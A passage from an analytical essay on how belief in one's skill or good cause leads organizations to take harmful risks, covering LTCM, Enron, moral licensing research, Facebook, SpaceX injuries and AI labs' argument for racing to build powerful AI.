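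Many of the fund's trades were bets that two prices would converge. It bought a bond that looked slightly cheap, borrowed and sold a similar one that looked slightly expensive, and waited for the gap to close. The gaps were small, so the fund had to borrow heavily to make a large profit. Its early returns were very high. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official inquiry by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts them at about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and just under 20% in 1997.

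At the end of 1997 the partners returned $2.7 billion to investors, which reduced the fund's capital to $4.8 billion, but they apparently did not reduce its bets. By the end of August 1998 it held more than $125 billion in assets. How thin its margin for error was depends on which capital figure one sets against those assets:

| Capital | Assets per dollar of capital | Fall in value that would wipe out the capital |
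|---|---|---|
| $7.5 billion, before the payout | $17 | 6.0% |
| $4.8 billion, at the start of 1998 | $26 | 3.8% |
| $2.3 billion, at the end of August 1998 | $54 | 1.8% |

The fund's bets partly offset one another, so an ordinary fall in bond prices would have caused smaller losses than the last column shows. The Working Group used the $4.8 billion figure and reported leverage of more than 25 to 1. Duchon and Burns give 50 to 1, probably because their source divided assets by the capital left after the losses. Both ratios are far above those of most hedge funds that reported to the regulator, which held less than $2 of assets per dollar of capital.

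Success also led LTCM into markets its partners knew less well. They had built their reputations in bonds, but by 1998 the fund was also trading shares and the debt of emerging economies. According to Duchon and Burns, it had no previous experience of Russia. The partners thought that betting in so many markets would protect them, because they would not lose money in all of them at once. But the Working Group pointed out that most of the bets relied on the same prediction, that the extra return investors demanded for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink.

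On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors everywhere rushed into the safest assets, and the gaps LTCM had expected to close widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August. Its positions were so large that selling them quickly would have driven prices further against it. Its losses for the year reached about $4.6 billion, which Duchon and Burns describe as debt. On September 23, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but provided none of the money.

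### Explaining the collapse

Mark Stein, who studies organizations, argued in *Human Relations* in 2003 that LTCM was a case of organizational narcissism. In his reading, the partners shared an unconscious belief that they were all-powerful and all-knowing, and they looked down on other people in the market. Duchon and Burns similarly write that the partners thought their risk calculations let them predict and control the future, and denied how bad their position was even as markets collapsed.

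The Working Group gave a simpler explanation, that the models relied too much on recent data from calm years and so underestimated both the size of possible shocks and the chance that different markets would fall together. Banks and other traders made similar mistakes, which a psychological flaw peculiar to LTCM can't explain. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie adds that other firms had seen LTCM's profits and copied its positions, so when some of them had to sell, their sales pushed prices against everyone else who held those positions. He also disputes that LTCM's partners trusted their models blindly.

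These two explanations account better than narcissism for why so many of the bets failed together, but they do less to explain why LTCM had so little capital to absorb the losses. It was the most highly leveraged of the large hedge funds reporting to the regulator, with nearly four times the assets of the next largest, and its partners had chosen to return capital to investors. Overconfidence would explain that choice, but so would greed, since higher leverage meant higher returns and fees on each dollar that remained. The partners also had large stakes in the fund and lost most of them, which suggests that they believed the bets were safe. This conclusion is much weaker than Stein's claim about their unconscious minds, but it is enough to connect belief in skill with the size of the bets.

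Lenders' belief in the partners' skill also mattered. Lenders could have demanded more information or collateral, but the Working Group found that they accepted very little disclosure, partly because of the partners' stature and record and partly because they wanted the fund's business. As a result, only the fund's own managers really limited how much it borrowed.

### Enron and the Dabhol power project

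The energy company Enron hired James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to advise on its huge Dabhol power project in India. Baker reported serious dangers, especially that the Indian government was not firmly committed. According to Duchon and Burns, Enron filed the report away and largely forgot it. A newly elected government then refused to support the project, much as Baker had feared, but Enron doubled its investment, relying on projections from the same division whose earlier forecasts for Dabhol had all been wrong. It lost about $900 million. Hindsight may have made the warning seem clearer than it was, but Baker gave it before the government refused its support. Duchon and Burns regard the decision to invest more as denial, though Enron's managers may also have been reluctant to leave because they hoped to recover the money already spent.

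## How belief in a good cause excuses harmful conduct

The partners of LTCM overrated their skill, but they did not see their fund as a good cause. People who see their company as one have another reason to accept harm, because they can weigh it against the good they expect to do. In *Beware of organizational saints*, Ashforth and Lange (2016) grant that people who see themselves as moral usually behave well, but argue that this self-image can encourage immoral behavior. One of their examples is tree-spiking, which is meant to save old forests from logging but puts loggers in real danger.

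Researchers have studied three ways belief in a good cause might excuse harmful conduct. Moral licensing means behaving less morally after behaving well. A moral halo is members' glorified view of their organization's mission, morals and people. Unethical pro-organizational behavior is misconduct by a member to help the organization, and it may come from plain loyalty to an employer that has no noble cause.

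### Moral licensing

In the best-known early experiments, from 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. Those participants then made more discriminatory choices than others in an imaginary hiring task. Psychologists have two main explanations for such results. People may feel that their good deeds make up for bad ones, or they may take their good record as proof that they are decent, so that a doubtful act looks innocent to them.

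*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of d = 0.31. This means that, on average, people who had just done something good behaved 0.31 standard deviations worse than people who had not. If behavior follows a bell curve, a random person from the first group will behave worse than a random person from the second about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no licensing effect.

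That estimate is probably too high. Journals prefer positive results, so studies that find no effect often go unpublished, and Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two statistical methods. One reduced the effect to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other to 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, add that the earlier reviews included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. In their broader collection, licensing appeared reliably only in studies that measured bad acts, such as cheating, and not in those that measured a drop in good ones,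 such as giving to charity.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly failed. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of the studies online, with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Of the 25 findings they tested, 8% showed licensing, compared with 73% of the findings in the original studies. Another 72% showed no clear effect, and the remaining 20% showed the opposite, with good behavior leading to more good behavior.

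Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these failures in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*. They pooled 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, and compared the experiments in which someone observed the participants with those in which nobody did. They measured effect size with Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d.

| | Before correcting for publication bias | After correcting |
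|---|---|---|
| Someone observed the participants | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Nobody observed the participants | 0.13 | −0.01 |

After the correction, the data on observed participants were about nine times as likely if moral licensing exists as if it does not. For unobserved participants, the data were about nine times as likely if it does not exist. People who take part online usually do so alone, which would explain why online replications find so little licensing. For the same reason, the audit by Donnelly and colleagues provides weaker evidence about licensing when people are observed.

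These results suggest that licensing has more to do with reputation than with a private sense of having earned a lapse. People who are seen doing good can expect others to judge a later lapse more kindly. Companies usually do their good deeds in public, by announcing donations, pledges or safety research, so their executives may risk a doubtful decision because they expect the benefit of the doubt. If so, public good deeds are more of a concern than private ones, and regulators and journalists should judge the decision on its own merits, without giving the company credit for its good deeds.

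But conditions in a company differ greatly from those in these experiments. In the experiments, the same person did both the good deed and the bad one, whereas in a company one department may run the charity program while another cuts the safety budget. Rotella and colleagues also compared results across different experiments, and those in which participants were observed may have differed from the rest in other ways. Finally, a good reputation among outsiders offers little protection for conduct that a company keeps secret, although colleagues can also see and judge that conduct.

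### Licensing in companies

Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong tested for licensing in firms in *License to Ill* (2013), a study of 49 Fortune 500 companies. Companies that had done more for social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly toward the people affected by their business. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a public display of being moral, which fits the later finding about observation. But 49 firms is a small sample, and the researchers could not assign good deeds at random. A company that expects a scandal may start a charity program to prepare for it, which would produce the same pattern without licensing.

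The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni avoided this problem with a field experiment, reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. They hired more than 3,000 people for a short online job and told some of them that the employer would also give money to charity. In the 2017 version of the paper, about 20% more workers cheated on their main task when the job came with a donation. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing companies. But these workers cheated their employer, whereas the worry about mission-driven firms is that employees will harm other people on the employer's behalf. They were also temporary workers with no reason to share the employer's beliefs.

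### The moral halo

The moral halo is closer to exceptionalism than licensing is, because it needs only a belief rather than an earlier good deed. De Bruin Cardoso, Kaptein and Meijs (2024), in *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness*, developed the idea for charities and other non-governmental organizations (NGOs), not technology firms. They propose that members of a charity often start with a reasonable view that it does good, and then glorify it. Harm can follow in three ways, which de Bruin Cardoso (2025) illustrates with examples.

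| Path | What members glorify | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The mission | The end justifies the means | A charity bypasses regulations to deliver aid quickly |
| Moral superiority | The organization's values | Its values override laws and social norms | Women on Waves offers abortions in countries where they are illegal |
| Moral naivety | The organization's people | Nobody sees a need for oversight | Managers are lenient after serious misconduct |

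The paths match the claims that make up exceptionalism fairly well. Moral justification starts from the importance of the work, and moral superiority is a claim to exemption. Moral naivety resembles the claim to be uniquely fit, but it concerns the staff's character more than their skill.

The Women on Waves example shows a difficulty with the framework. Someone who thinks that women have a right to abortion will see the organization's work as justified disobedience, not as the effect of a halo. People have often been right to put their own morals above the law. An observer who calls a case moral superiority in the bad sense has to judge that the organization's values were wrong, or that it had no good reason to trust them over other people's.

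Researchers have so far tested the framework only weakly. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) drew on 34 interviews with NGO staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behavior. The researchers linked 92% of the cases to the halo: 22% through moral justification, 25% through moral superiority and 45% through moral naivety. The test is weak because the study had no comparison group of organizations without a halo, and the three paths are broad enough to cover most misconduct. Lax oversight, for example, also occurs in companies that nobody idealizes.

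Surveys have since measured the belief itself. Rotterdam School of Management's *New research reveals how charities' moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour* reports that 256 charity employees surveyed in 2023 strongly believed that their cause was "sacred" and "extraordinarily important". De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, built the first questionnaire to measure the halo and found that it was associated with unethical behavior. This was a real test, because they could have found no association, but it does not show which came first. Employees who have already behaved unethically may idealize their charity to feel better about what they did.

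In the interview study, people who trusted their colleagues too much to check on them accounted for twice as many cases as zealots who knowingly broke rules for the cause. If those proportions are even roughly right, excessive trust is the bigger problem. Ordinary supervision would help with those cases without requiring anyone to give up the mission.

### Misconduct on the employer's behalf

*Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) introduced the idea of unethical pro-organizational behavior. Researchers usually measure it with a short questionnaire. Typical items ask employees how far they agree that they would misrepresent the truth to make their organization look good, or keep bad news about its products from customers. *Comportamiento Antiético Observado en el Trabajo y Comportamiento Antiético Proorganizacional* describes a six-item version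 adapted for Brazil and given to 1,219 employees.

People who identify strongly with their employer, feeling its successes and failures as their own, report only slightly more unethical behavior on its behalf. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) pooled 31 samples with 8,861 people and found a correlation of 0.188 between identification and this behavior, even after correcting for imprecise measurement. Identification therefore accounts for about 3.5% of the differences between people in how much they report. In the original studies by Umphress and colleagues, the effect of identification depended on whether employees also believed in returning favors.

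When employees act unethically on their employer's behalf, self-interest seems to matter more than wanting to help the employer. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) found that traits and attitudes connected with self-interest had an average correlation of 0.33 with this behavior, compared with 0.09 for those connected with wanting to help the employer. This is evidence against the view that devotion leads decent people to behave badly. An employee who hides a defect may say it was for the company while also hoping for a bonus or a promotion.

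In *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) analyzed 67 samples with 20,957 people. Employees who cared more about being moral reported less unethical behavior intended to help their employer, while those who felt entitled to special treatment reported more. So caring about morality does not seem to be the problem either. The danger may lie in thinking that one's goodness has earned a privilege, which is much closer to the claim of exemption than to ordinary conscientiousness.

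Nearly all of this evidence comes from what employees say about themselves. Some will hide what they have done, which makes misconduct look rarer than it is. Others will say they "would" lie for the company but never do it. When the same person answers questions about loyalty and misconduct in one sitting, a habit of agreeing with statements can also create a false correlation between the two. A single survey can't establish that loyalty came before the misconduct. In *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior*, Zou, Wang and Liu (2025) found much the same weakness in research on how employees feel after such misconduct, most of which relies on one-time surveys or people's recent memories.

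Two further results matter for companies with a strong sense of purpose. In *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people who report acting unethically to help their company also tend to report doing more to help at work beyond their duties (a correlation of 0.226). Managers who look for bad employees may therefore overlook some of the people most willing to lie for them. UD Business Review's *Commitment with Consequences* summarizes a study by Julia Fulmore and colleagues, who linked emotional commitment to this misconduct in cultures that stressed rules or competition but found no significant link in cultures that stressed trust and teamwork. This goes against the idea that close-knit, warm companies are especially prone to it, although trust may still lead to the lax oversight that the halo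 research describes.

### Facebook's growth memo and Myanmar

On June 18, 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president at Facebook, posted an internal memo called "The Ugly". He wrote that the company connects people, which was why "all the work we do in growth is justified". His examples included "questionable contact importing practices", by which Facebook collected users' address books. He accepted that someone might die because bullies or terrorists had used the service. Even so, he wrote, anything that let Facebook connect more people more often was "*de facto* good".

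This is an almost pure example of moral justification, because Bosworth named the harm, accepted it, and gave the mission as the reason. He did not appeal to any past good deed, so moral licensing does not fit.

BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth responded that he did not agree with it and had not agreed even when he wrote it. He said he had wanted to start a debate, and that the memo was one of the most unpopular things he had ever written inside the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it, and that the company had never believed the ends justify the means.

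Both men had reason to distance themselves from the memo once it was public. But an executive trying to start an argument may well exaggerate, and if employees objected at the time, the memo is poor evidence of what they generally believed. It is better evidence that the reasoning was familiar at Facebook, since Bosworth would probably not have tried to provoke people with an idea nobody held. The growth practices he mentioned were also real, whether or not he believed the argument for them.

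From August 2017, Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading for years on Facebook, which for most people in Myanmar was the same thing as the internet. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective". Researchers and local groups had warned the company repeatedly since 2013, but Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence.

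The neglect in Myanmar started years before Bosworth wrote the memo, so the memo is not a good explanation for it. Moral justification would mean that managers understood the danger and accepted it for the sake of connecting people, but from the record they seem not to have taken the danger seriously. A belief that connecting people is good in itself could have contributed, because it makes a hate campaign on the service harder to imagine. Commercial motives explain the neglect about as well, since new users counted as growth while Burmese-speaking reviewers cost money. Showing that the mission made the difference would require evidence that managers cited it when they decided how many reviewers to hire.

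### Worker injuries at SpaceX

The evidence on motives is more direct at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose declared goal is to take people to Mars. A November 2023 Reuters investigation, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Reuters*, documented at least 600 injuries there since 2014, including eight accidents that led to amputations, and one death. Lonnie LeBlanc, a new employee, died in 2014 when a gust of wind blew him off a load of foam insulation. He was sitting on it to hold it down on a trailer because he and his co-workers had no straps.

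In January 2022, part of a rocket engine broke off during a pressure test and fractured the skull of a technician, Francisco Cabada, who was still in a coma when Reuters published its story. Former employees said that engineers had already found a flaw in the part but that a redesigned version was not ready. Managers had also rejected a new training program because it would cause delays.

Several employees connected this record to the mission. Tom Moline, a former SpaceX engineer, told Reuters that the company "justifies casting aside anything that could stand in the way" of reaching Mars and saving humanity, and that this included worker safety. SpaceX had fired Moline after he helped write an open letter criticizing Musk and management, so he had a grievance. But Reuters also saw an email in which Gwynne Shotwell, the chief operating officer, told him and others to focus on getting "humanity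 to Mars as quickly as possible". More than a dozen current and former employees said that safety was lax partly because people believed the company was on an urgent quest. This is strong evidence that the belief existed and that managers used it against critics, but weaker evidence that it caused particular injuries.

SpaceX did not answer Reuters's questions. It told California's workplace safety regulator, in a reply about the Cabada accident, that it trained its workers extensively, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, and that the "responsible engineer" for the part was accountable for its safety. Two former executives said that SpaceX's leaders thought the company should not have to meet the same standard as competitors because it handled more missions and manufacturing. By this account, the leaders justified the exemption by the amount of work, not the goodness of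 the cause. Their reasoning is poor because injury rates already adjust for hours worked. One of the two executives said that the leaders blamed the high rates on a young workforce in a dangerous industry, which is more plausible. Chris Cunnington, a former SpaceX engineer, thought that the company balanced speed and safety well.

How bad SpaceX's injury rates look depends on which industry average they are compared with. Reuters used the average for makers of missiles and space vehicles, 0.8 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers. jatan.space's *A worrisome report on safety issues at SpaceX* argues that an average of 1.2 or 1.4 would be fairer, because SpaceX also makes engines and other parts.

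| SpaceX site | Rate per 100 workers, 2022 | Multiple of 0.8 | Multiple of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownsville, Texas | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| McGregor, Texas | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Hawthorne, California | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Redmond, Washington | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Even on the more generous comparison, Brownsville's injury rate was more than three times the average. But workers at Redmond, who had the same employer and the same mission, were no more likely to get hurt than others in the industry, so a shared belief can't be the whole explanation. Brownsville is the center of the Mars program, so the sense of urgency may have been stronger there. People there also welded rocket parts in tents for up to 12 hours a day, under deadlines that Musk helped set. Regulators had fined SpaceX a total of $50,836 for the death and seven serious incidents, which was too little to matter much.

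Injury rates at SpaceX remained above the industry average after the publicity. Brownsville's rate had risen to 5.9 in 2023, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Injury rates for Musk's SpaceX exceed industry average for second year* (2024). The highest rate Reuters singled out that year was 7.6, in the unit that recovers rocket boosters from the Pacific Ocean. The danger of working at sea is an obvious alternative to explaining that rate by the company's Mars mission. In 2024, the first full year after the investigation, the Brownsville site, now called Starbase, had a rate of 4.27, almost six times the average for comparable companies, according to TechCrunch's *SpaceX worker injury rates at Starbase outpace industry rivals* (2025).

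The trade publication ISHN reports that in January 2026 the federal safety regulator issued SpaceX seven serious citations, with penalties of $115,850, over a crane collapse at a Starbase test site, and that a 25-year-old contractor died there in May after falling from scaffolding. SpaceX is contesting the crane penalties. It also fought a $6,000 fine in Washington state at a two-day hearing (Ford, 2026, *SpaceX fights $6,000 WA fine for toxic exposure*). Workers there had filed dozens of internal complaints about symptoms they blamed on chemicals from a neighboring production lab. Employers without a mission also contest safety fines, so these disputes are weaker evidence about SpaceX's beliefs than the rejected training program is.

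## The argument that it is better for us to build it than for others

At SpaceX, the goal of reaching Mars competed with worker safety. Leaders of AI labs often make a stronger argument, that by building a dangerous technology they reduce the danger from it. They expect someone to build very powerful AI whatever they do, and they think it will go better if they build it before a less careful developer does. If they are right, a lab that slows down may make the world less safe.

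### What the labs' leaders have argued

Altman made the argument before OpenAI existed. In a May 25, 2015 email to Elon Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, with the technology belonging to the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". According to Tom's Hardware, Musk also feared that Demis Hassabis of Google-owned DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship".

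The founders meant to rely on formal rules as well as their own good character. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

Anthropic's early argument was that safety must be studied on frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities and some safety methods work only on large models. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this need as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic admitted that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It left most of its capabilities work unpublished to avoid speeding up progress. It also trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the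 best public models had narrowed.

A lab slightly behind the leader could do that research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a larger claim for the "race to the top", his term for a strategy in which a lab shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the whole industry. In an October 2026 reply to a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei wrote that this strategy is "hugely more effective" when the company pursuing it is one of the leaders (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

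Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported this as a claim that the strategy "only works" at the frontier, which is stronger than what Amodei wrote. If being near the frontier merely gives a lab more influence, the lab still has to weigh that extra influence against the danger of going faster.

### When speeding up lowers the risk

Suppose that a lab has probability p of being in the lead when AI becomes able to cause a disaster. The probability of disaster is a if this lab leads and b if a rival does. Then:

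total risk = pa + (1 − p)b

Speeding up raises the lab's chance of leading by d. It also adds e to both a and b, because everyone has less time to make the technology safe. The total becomes:

(p + d)(a + e) + (1 − p − d)(b + e) = pa + (1 − p)b − d(b − a) + e

Speeding up therefore lowers the risk only if the gain in the chance of leading (d), multiplied by the lab's safety advantage over its rival (b − a), exceeds the risk that the extra speed adds (e).

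For example, suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if a particular lab leads. The lab can raise its chance of leading from 40% to 50%, but doing so would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, whoever leads.

| Chance of disaster if a rival leads | Total risk before speeding up | Total risk after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0% | 15.5% | −0.5 |
| 15% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0 |
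| 12% | 11.2% | 11.5% | +0.3 |

If the lab believes the first row is true but the last row is actually true, it will make the world more dangerous while sincerely trying to make it safer. A lab that believes it is uniquely fit to build AI is assuming something about the size of its advantage, b − a, which nobody has measured. People in experiments overrated even groups they had joined by chance, so lab employees probably overrate their own lab's advantage.

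The advantage also depends on how hard AI safety turns out to be. Being careful makes little difference if safety is easy, because a careless developer will probably avoid disaster too, or if it is impossible, because a careful developer will also fail. The difference b − a can be large only between these extremes. Mowshowitz similarly writes that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them. In *Core views*, Anthropic considered all of these possibilities and wrote that it should act as though the pessimistic one might be true until it had enough evidence against it, but a lab gains almost nothing by leading in that case.

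It is hard to put a number on e, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason to think it is not negligible. The paper uses a model by Joe Carlsmith in which a developer stays safe as long as the most capable AI it could handle safely is more capable than any it has built. Researchers can use each generation of AI to work on safety until the next one replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation, so safety research has made less progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

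### Two labs that each think they are safer

Now suppose that there are two labs with equal chances of leading, and that each thinks disaster has a 10% chance if it leads and a 20% chance if the other does. Either can speed up on the same terms as before. One of the labs will see the total risk like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| This lab holds back | 15.0% | 16.5% |
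| This lab speeds up | 14.5% | 16.0% |

To each lab, speeding up looks 0.5 points safer than holding back, whatever the other does. So both speed up, neither gains a lead, and the risk is 1 point higher than if both had held back. Neither lab is greedy; they disagree only about which of them is safer, and at least one must be wrong.

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised much the same objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against "SURA" (Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness), the view that careful labs must stop whatever their rivals do. Alexander wanted to keep open a fallback in which careful labs build the longest lead they can and then use that time to make AI safe. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, because in both cases the argument is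 that AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore go faster.

An argument that every side can use may still be right for one of them, but a lab's sincerity doesn't show that the argument is right in its case. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that his first choice is a mutual pause including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. That fits the table, where both labs would rather hold back together than race. Alexander and Buterin still disagree about how a careful lab should behave if nobody agrees to a pause.

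### Rivalry and safety in a race model

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

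When two teams know each other's capabilities, the trailing team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth about s − lead to the trailing team, while losing is worth (1 − enmity) × s. The trailing team therefore prefers to overtake if s is greater than lead ÷ enmity, so the leader can't choose a safety level above that without being overtaken.

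With a lead of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe if the other team's enmity is 0.2. If the enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.5, so the risk of disaster is at least 50%. At an enmity of 1, the risk is at least 80%. A trailing lab that thinks nobody else can be trusted has high enmity, so its belief can make the race more dangerous even if it never wins.

The model also supports part of Amodei's case, because a longer lead lets a careful leader be safer. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues similarly that labs need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. (The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.) But Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can raise the danger, which counts against founding another lab to make the race safer. Surprisingly, they also found the danger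 grows when teams know more about each other.

Fear of a catastrophe may not slow such a race down. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), everyone suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between moving first and letting a rival do so. The players therefore race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Both arguments are theoretical, and real leaders may care more than the model's players about causing the disaster themselves.

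### The unilateralist's curse

Even without a race, altruists who act on their own judgment will take too many risks. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases in which any one of several people can do something that affects all of them. If each decides alone, someone will act more often than is best for the group, because one person who overrates the benefits is enough.

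To see how large this effect can be, suppose that five labs are equally safe, but each estimates its safety advantage over the others with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On the figures above, speeding up looks worthwhile to a lab that thinks its advantage is more than 5 points. Each lab has a 16% chance of making this mistake, but the chance that at least one of the five makes it is 58%.

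Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. If a lab had to convince a majority of the five labs, each judging that lab's advantage independently, its chance of going ahead by mistake would fall from 16% to about 3%. A vote would help less in practice, because rivals have their own reasons to say no and the labs' errors are unlikely to be independent, since their staff read the same research.

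The curse also affects who starts a lab, because founders are likely to be the people who think most highly of their own advantage. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over concerns about its commitment to safety. Each group may have been right about its predecessor, but we would expect the same behavior if they had merely overrated themselves. Each also added a competitor to the race.

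### Influence from the front

The best reply on the labs' behalf is that a leader can make its rivals safer. If being at the frontier lets a lab cut its rivals' risk b by some amount n, the condition for speeding up becomes:

d(b − a) + (1 − p − d)n > e

In the unfavorable case above, where the true risk with a rival in the lead is 12%, speeding up now lowers the total risk if n is more than 0.6 points, so a small improvement in rivals' conduct would be enough. But a successful race to the top weakens the case for speeding up again, because it narrows the difference between the careful lab and the others.

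It is hard to tell how much Anthropic has influenced its rivals. CA23 (2026) accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay, that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that other labs may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they faced the same regulatory pressure. Amodei's list of costly decisions includes support for SB 53, California's AI safety law. Influence through legislation is easier to believe than influence by example, since a law applies to rivals whether or not they choose to follow Anthropic.

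The argument also requires a leader to use its lead for safety, and there is some evidence that Anthropic has done so. According to Constantin, Amodei said that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He wrote that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But by October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead when it matters most, which would leave little time for safety research.

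Staying in front has also changed what Anthropic does. In 2023 it did not want to advance the pace of progress, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that it is now developing AI twice as quickly as it did last year, even though Amodei has called for a slowdown. His position may still be consistent, because a lab in the two-lab example would also prefer a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down alone. Even so, the faster development means e has probably grown.

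### Whether holding back would change anything

Altman's phrase "going to happen anyway" is also relevant to e. If a lab that held back would lose its researchers and investors to rivals, AI would arrive about as soon without it, so e would be close to zero and even a small safety advantage would justify speeding up. Decker argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks.

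A small lab can reasonably reply that it barely changes how fast everyone goes, but this reply is much weaker for a large lab. A lab influential enough to change who wins is probably also influential enough to change the pace, so it can't easily claim a large effect on one and a tiny effect on the other.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. But Mowshowitz accepts what he regards as Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures that go well don't include one. If so, someone has to plan for a race that continues.

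Labs also have an option between racing and giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals do not follow. The lab would lose part of its lead but learn whether others would also hold back. Irving acknowledges that the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

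In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he does not know whether being safer than the others makes it right to join the race, but he is confident that anyone who joins for that reason has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. The two-lab example supports him because, by each lab's own estimate, an agreement to hold back avoids twice as much risk as speeding up alone. A lab that believes its own argument should therefore work very hard for an agreement that binds its rivals too.

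### Should altruists be neutral about risk?

Some altruists have a further argument for taking large risks. For most people, a second million dollars adds much less to their lives than the first, so it makes sense not to gamble the first to win the second. But for a donor who buys malaria nets, the second million does about as much good as the first, because the problem is so large. They conclude that such donors should maximize the expected amount of money, however likely they are to end up with nothing.

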